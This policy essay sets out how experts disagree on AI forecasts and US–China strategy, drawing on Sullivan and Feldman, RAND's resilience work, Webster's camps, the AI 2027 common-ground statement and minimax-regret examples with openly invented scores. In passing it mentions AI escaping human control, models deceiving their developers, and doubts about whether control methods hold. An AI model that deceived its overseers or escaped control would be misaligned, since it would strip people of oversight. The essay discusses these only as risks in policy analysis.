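Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for *Foreign Affairs*, say that confident arguments about AI policy rest on hidden assumptions about the future. Sullivan is the former national security advisor, and Feldman is a law student who built AI systems for the US government. They ask three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight possible worlds. The questions need different experts:

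| Question | Possible answers | Class | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI progress accelerate? | It leads to superintelligence, or it stays uneven and levels off for a long time | Capability | Capability forecasters |
| Is catching up easy? | Rivals quickly copy or steal breakthroughs, or they can't reproduce the chips, data and skills behind them | Mostly capability | Machine-learning and chip specialists; intelligence officers on theft |
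| Is China racing? | It is pushing for the frontier, or it is spreading existing AI and planning to imitate | Strategic | China specialists |

The same policy can be right in one world and harmful in another. If superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as enforcement allows and consider a new Manhattan Project. If AI levels off and copying is easy, but China is still racing, they think export controls would achieve less and might backfire. The United States might then do better to give away safe versions of its models, so that other countries build on American systems instead of Chinese ones.

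They advise the government to pick the world it considers most likely as its base case, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous of the other worlds. They also want it to have a plan ready for each of the eight worlds, and intelligence agencies to watch for signs that the odds have changed.

Picking a base case reopens the experts' dispute, because someone has to say which world is likeliest. Even the likeliest world may not be very likely. If the government is 60% confident of each of its three answers, and the answers are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). But the answers are connected. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence, so the worlds in which China stays out of the race might not last long.

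Sullivan and Feldman's scheme has no separate question about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. They discuss the danger in several of their worlds, but they would add the question only once superintelligence was clearly within reach. That might be too late for a slowdown, and control is one of the main questions in judging a bill to slow AI development.

### Planning for the worst

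Events abroad have often forced American presidents to abandon their plans. The attacks of September 11 ended George W. Bush's effort to reduce the country's commitments, and the Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that officials could foresee many of the forces behind such events but mostly failed to plan for their most difficult forms. They want officials, whether bullish or bearish about AI, to prepare for an AI crisis this decade.

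Experts can agree to prepare for a disaster while disagreeing about how likely it is. Suppose a $1 billion programme would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance is 20%, the programme saves $100 billion on average, and if it is 1%, it still saves $5 billion. Experts who hold either estimate can support the programme, but they have to agree that it would work. Their disagreement about the risk would matter again for an expensive measure such as a long pause.

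The experts also have to agree on which outcome is worst. A forecaster might say an AI that escapes human control, while a strategist might say a nuclear war over a datacentre. Hardened datacentres help against an attack but could also protect a runaway AI.

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) argues that because the experts disagree, policy should make resilience its central aim. It defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Frelinger and Mueller apply a similar idea to rivalry between states. Their Rideout strategy is for the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course it takes, and to keep as many options as possible afterwards, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says they aren't committed to a particular definition of AGI and that most of their argument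 applies to any AI with similar capabilities.

Rideout assumes that a well-prepared country can survive a rival's lead in AI, though it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If the leader could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, as the case for racing assumes, resilience might only delay defeat. The United States would also need forecasts of which AI-enabled weapons to prepare for. Rideout appeals most to people who already doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive.

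*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes an economic argument for resilience. It subtracts the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption from a country's gains from AI, so a country that handles accidents well could come out ahead of one with better models. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems will sometimes fail however carefully people run them. The argument works if countries can recover from the accidents. If the first serious loss of control could be permanent, as some AI safety researchers fear, nobody would be able to apply the lessons from it. Jackson's strategy therefore depends on a premise about AI capabilities, that early failures will be survivable.

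### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) divides people who work on AI and national security into three camps. Sprinters think human-level AI is imminent and will give the first country to build it a lasting, perhaps permanent, advantage. Marathoners expect AI to improve and spread gradually, one industry at a time. Skeptics think human-level AI is decades away, if it comes at all, and compare the excitement to the dot-com bubble.

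Webster, who works on energy and Indo-Pacific security at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, spends much of his article on what each camp would buy. Sprinters would build enormous datacentres for training and might cancel a new fighter aircraft or submarine to pay for them. Marathoners would build smaller datacentres near the people using AI, with solar panels and batteries to help power them. Skeptics would spend the money on ships and missiles.

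He recommends the marathon for now, partly because human-level AI "appears unlikely in the near-term". He gives little evidence for this technological forecast, and he admits that AI has consistently progressed faster than experts predicted. If he thought human-level AI was likely within three years, then by his own account the United States should go "all-out" to get it first.

Webster's forecast looks less safe than it did in August 2025. A year later, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI regularly made impressive breakthroughs in mathematics and was superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. METR has since found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Kokotajlo's dates for automated coding and the step after it put superintelligence at around 2029. But most of this progress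 is in work that a computer or an expert can check. In 2026, Metaculus users still expected AGI in 2032, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected it around 2050. Webster's forecast has held up reasonably well if "near-term" meant 2026, but if it meant by 2030, an aide shouldn't rely on it without asking several forecasters.

Webster's other reason is that a country running a marathon can speed up if it needs to. This argument works without a predicted date for human-level AI, as long as the country gets enough warning. If new datacentres and power stations take three years to build, and convincing evidence of human-level AI appears only one year ahead, the country will start its sprint two years late. Webster himself says people recognise advances in AI only after a lag. He suggests preparing in advance for a very large datacentre campus, which would shorten the delay.

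The camps also tie forecasts to strategies, but someone can agree with the sprinters about the date and still think that sprinting is the most dangerous response. Webster lists Amodei as a sprinter, and Amodei does expect very powerful AI soon, but in September 2026 he called for companies to slow down.

Advice to ignore forecasts can also rest on a forecast. CNAS's *Trump Must Rebalance America's AI Strategy* (2024) warned against staking most of the country's AI strategy on uncertain projections about the largest models. It compared this to the Defense Department betting its manufacturing future on the 3D printing craze of the 2010s. The warning about uncertainty is sound, but the comparison will persuade only readers who already expect AI to disappoint.

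### Opposite forecasts, similar policies

In July 2025, several people with opposed views of AI spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. They included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who argues with Arvind Narayanan in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who also attended, then drafted a joint statement, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Larsen and Kapoor revised it with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan.

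They agree that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current AI control nuclear weapons, datacentres or government decisions. They want independent auditors to test the most advanced systems during and after training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They think governments should employ enough technical experts to follow what the companies are doing, and should watch for any company secretly improving its AI very rapidly. They also think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because people learn about its faults by using it.

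This is good evidence that someone can support audits without taking a side on superintelligence. But the two sides also shared a forecast for the next few years. Both thought that human-level AI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, and that at the start of that year AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science on its own. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 cast some doubt on the second prediction, though how much depends on whether mathematics counts as science and how much help the AI had.

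Their agreement is also narrower than it looks. Kapoor and Narayanan expect ways of controlling AI other than alignment to keep working, while the *AI 2027* group expects them to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Both would send in an auditor, but they might well disagree about what to do if the auditor found that a powerful model was deceiving its developers. The *AI 2027* group has since proposed much more than the statement contains. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours, 2026) describes the deal in the group's *AI 2040* scenario, under which the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance. Someone who expects AI to be a normal technology has much less reason to accept the burdens of such a deal.

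Everyone who worked on the statement was mainly an expert on AI, and it doesn't cover export controls, sabotage or China's likely response. Predd and colleagues also look for common ground between governments. According to a summary by a research centre at Fudan University, which has translated the RAND paper into Chinese, they think the United States and China both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". That is plausible, but each government may think the other's lead in AI would foreclose its own self-determination. Strategists would have to judge whether the shared interest could support an agreement.

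Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, offer more specific advice. They aren't sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they look for "low-regret" policies. Such a policy should cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates its own research. It should also limit only the activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, without penalising the more cautious companies and countries or creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. They would give the government's centre for testing AI at least $84 million a year, and pay for technology that lets countries check each other's use of chips without exposing secrets. They say barely 50 people in the world work on that technology.

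Fist and colleagues also recommend extending the American lead over China and spying more on Chinese laboratories. They expect a longer lead to give more time for safety work and strengthen American diplomats' position in negotiations. A strategist who thinks Beijing might attack if it fell too far behind would deeply regret extending the lead. Fist and colleagues have tested their list mainly against uncertainty about the technology, and strategists would need to test it against uncertainty about China.

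### Robust choice and regret

A robust policy does acceptably well in every scenario, even if it isn't the best in any. The statistician Leonard Savage described a more exact rule, minimax regret, in 1951. Regret is the difference between what a policy achieves in a scenario and what the best available policy would have achieved there. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest, and it doesn't use probabilities.

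Suppose the legislator can support a government-funded race, the bill to slow development, or a preparation programme that lets the companies set the pace and pays for audits, verification technology and better-protected datacentres. The table gives each policy an invented score out of 100 in each of three scenarios, with its regret in brackets.

| Policy | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Plateau | Largest regret |
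|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10 (40) | 80 (0) | 50 (10) | 40 |
| Slow down | 50 (0) | 40 (40) | 55 (5) | 40 |
| Prepare | 35 (15) | 65 (15) | 60 (0) | 15 |

Under minimax regret, the legislator would prepare, because preparing never scores more than 15 points below the best policy. A legislator who took "assume the worst" literally would instead compare each policy's lowest score and choose to slow down, which never scores below 40.

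If the experts accept these scores, they can also agree on preparing without agreeing about takeoff. The forecaster in the earlier example gave the three scenarios chances of 20%, 50% and 30%. Weighting the scores by those chances gives preparing 57.5, racing 57 and slowing down 46.5. The strategist, who gave them 2%, 28% and 70%, would get 60.9, 57.6 and 50.7. Someone with more extreme views would still disagree. For example, slowing down would score higher than preparing for anyone who ruled out a plateau and gave a fast takeoff more than a 62.5% chance.

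In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) proposes a different kind of rule. She thinks leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but that everyone has reason to prevent grave harm to anyone. She concludes that leaders should first rule out strategies that carry a catastrophic and irreversible risk, and pursue national advantage only with those that remain. If any score below 30 stood for such a catastrophe, this rule would exclude racing. But someone has to set a limit on acceptable risk, which is a value judgment, and then estimate which strategies exceed that limit. If every strategy carries some risk of catastrophe, a very strict limit would rule them all out.

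### Whose numbers are in the table?

Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but it does require scores, which are also expert judgments. Preparing scores 35 in a fast takeoff only if audits and protected datacentres would still help when AI was improving extremely quickly. If engineers thought they would barely help and lowered the score to 5, preparing's regret in a fast takeoff would rise to 45, giving it the largest regret of the three.

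The outcome in RAND's game-theory paper on the race depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. Under the initial payoffs, the United States and China sabotage each other. But Philip Root then adds dangers that build up over time, such as misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

The scores can also contain hidden assumptions about how a rival will react. If China sees the United States protecting its datacentres, it may conclude that it has to attack soon or lose the chance. Suppose preparing is worth 70 in a slow takeoff if China stays calm and 20 if it attacks. The 65 in the table then assumes a 10% chance of an attack (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20). Preparing remains the better choice under minimax regret until that chance exceeds 60%. But if the forecaster weights the scores by his probabilities, racing becomes the better choice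 once the chance exceeds 12%. The aide should therefore ask China specialists how Beijing would interpret the construction work, which the policy's supporters may see as purely defensive.

Under minimax regret, adding a bad option can also change which of the others wins. Suppose someone proposes shutting down all advanced AI by force, and the experts score this at 90 in a fast takeoff and 0 otherwise. Its largest regret is 80, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But it raises the best score in a fast takeoff to 90, which increases the largest regret from preparing from 15 to 55. The largest regret from slowing down stays at 40, so slowing down wins instead. The aide should check whether the result depends on a proposal that nobody would adopt.

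### Decisions with a deadline

Waiting for the experts to agree can take so long that a policy no longer works. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that would both prefer mutual restraint but can't directly see whether the other is complying. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, it chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

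In this model, inspections deter cheating less as AGI gets closer, because less time remains to punish it. Suppose a government gains 6 points by cheating, and its rival would catch it at once and impose sanctions that take away 1 point a year until AGI arrives. The government would end up 4 points worse off if it cheated ten years before AGI, but 4 points better off if it cheated two years before. Shortly before AGI arrives, only penalties that continue afterward could still deter cheating, and the two governments would need to arrange those beforehand.

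A state also can't prove that it is complying if it doesn't know what its own companies are doing. RAND therefore recommends that governments act early to set up compute registers, datacentre inspections and incident reporting, so that an agreement stays possible. If the legislator votes against such measures because the experts disagree about AGI, and AGI then turns out to be close, she may no longer be able to choose restraint.

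Leaders might also have to settle the dispute themselves at very short notice. *Infinite Potential* describes a RAND exercise in which participants debated how China could endanger American security if it reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. That is a mixed premise, and if officials had never asked forecasters and strategists to work on it together, they would have to start during the crisis.
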